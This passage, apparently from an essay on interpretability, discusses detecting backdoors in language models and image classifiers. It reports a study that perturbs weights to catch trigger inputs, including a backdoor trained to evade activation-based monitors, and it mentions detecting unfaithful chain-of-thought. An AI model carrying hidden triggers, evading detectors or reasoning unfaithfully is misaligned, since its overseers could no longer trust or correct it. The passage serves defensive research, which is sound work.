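The detector for Mistral still scored 0.926 on cases where Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer. This seems to meet the proposal's requirement, since only the reason for the output differs. However, the detector may have recognised the type of name rather than the faulty rule. Detection was easier on most tasks when the researchers used only the names Alice and Bob, which suggests that the names helped.

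Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, look for anomalies without using activations. They make many small changes to the network's weights and record how its loss (a measure of error) varies on the new input and on trusted inputs. For the new input, they measure the loss against the network's own answer, since nobody has supplied the right one. Suppose the network recognises aeroplanes by their wings. A change that damages its wing detector will raise the loss on all ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. If the network calls a picture an aeroplane because of a checkerboard trigger, the loss on that picture will vary differently. They therefore treat a low correlation between the losses on the new input and on trusted inputs as a sign of an anomaly.

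They tested this on backdoored versions of the language model Gemma 2 2B, comparing it with four detectors that read activations:

| Trigger | Best rival (AUC) | Keenan and colleagues (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase, after 1,024 training examples | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed phrase, after 4,096 training examples | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Biography that suggests the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
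| Backdoor trained to evade detectors that read activations | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are excellent results, particularly for the biography, which has no fixed wording to detect. The results for image classifiers depended more on the conditions. The researchers scored each method on both blocking the backdoor and preserving normal accuracy, with 0.5 as the score for doing nothing. When 5 per cent of the training data contained the trigger, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best rival averaged 0.83. When only 0.1 per cent did, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers also chose the alarm threshold that gave the highest score, which someone using the detector on unknown attacks couldn't do.

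The method needs trusted inputs on which the network gives the right answer *in the right way*, and outputs alone can't establish that. The method also can't distinguish a harmful mechanism from one that is merely unfamiliar. If the designer of the five-letter network had intended the exception for "bb", the monitor described above would still flag "bbaaa".

The output of anomaly detection is also just a number. Like the label "backdoored", it doesn't describe any parts or steps, although it concerns one input instead of the whole network. Keenan and colleagues expect other interpretability methods to be used on the flagged cases. Anomaly detection therefore shows that a question about a single output can be important for safety, but that answering it doesn't always require explaining the output.

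### Why a program may make separate traces unnecessary

Someone who has a correct program can object that the single-output requirement adds nothing. Running the RASP program on "bbaaa" and printing each variable produces the same trace that an investigator would get from the network with much more work. The program also produces a trace for each of the other 31 strings, and it can't be recovered from any single trace.

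The objection holds for programs whose variables match the network's parts. The rival program, which compares the whole string with "bbaaa", also prints a trace with the right answer, but the key line of that trace is a comparison the network never made. An approximate program has this problem too, and may also get the answer wrong. It therefore seems fair to impose the application requirement on any whole-model explanation presented as mechanistic, and to test each such explanation by intervening on the network during particular runs.

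Collecting traces is also a poor way to find rare exceptions, because a random sample of inputs will probably not include the trigger. But unlike ordinary tests, traces can reveal part of a mechanism even on inputs where it doesn't change the output. Ten random strings for the five-letter network will probably not include "bbaaa", but they have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one string that opens with "bb". A trace of any such string would show the flag turning on, and a careful investigator would ask what it was for. Traces of other strings wouldn't help with a network that checked for exactly "bbaaa", since its flag would stay off for all of them.

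### When a trace needs explaining

The claim that a program provides traces without extra work holds only if people can use them. Running the 16-million-line program from the decompilation study on a single string would produce a trace about as long as the program and no easier to read. Attribution graphs have the same problem on a smaller scale, because even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

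A graph also usually explains only one token, while an answer may contain hundreds. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. This makes the analysis manageable, but the result depends on which tokens the researchers selected.

Shortening a trace requires judging which steps mattered, and this can be difficult even when the full trace is short. On "bbabb", the five-letter network returns "b" even with its flag turned off. It also returns "b" if the flag stays on and the investigator raises the share of a's from 0.2 to 0.8. Either the flag or the letter count would have been enough on its own to produce "b". A complete record includes both, but it doesn't determine which one to give as the reason for the answer. To show that each was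 sufficient, the investigator has to rerun the network with something changed.
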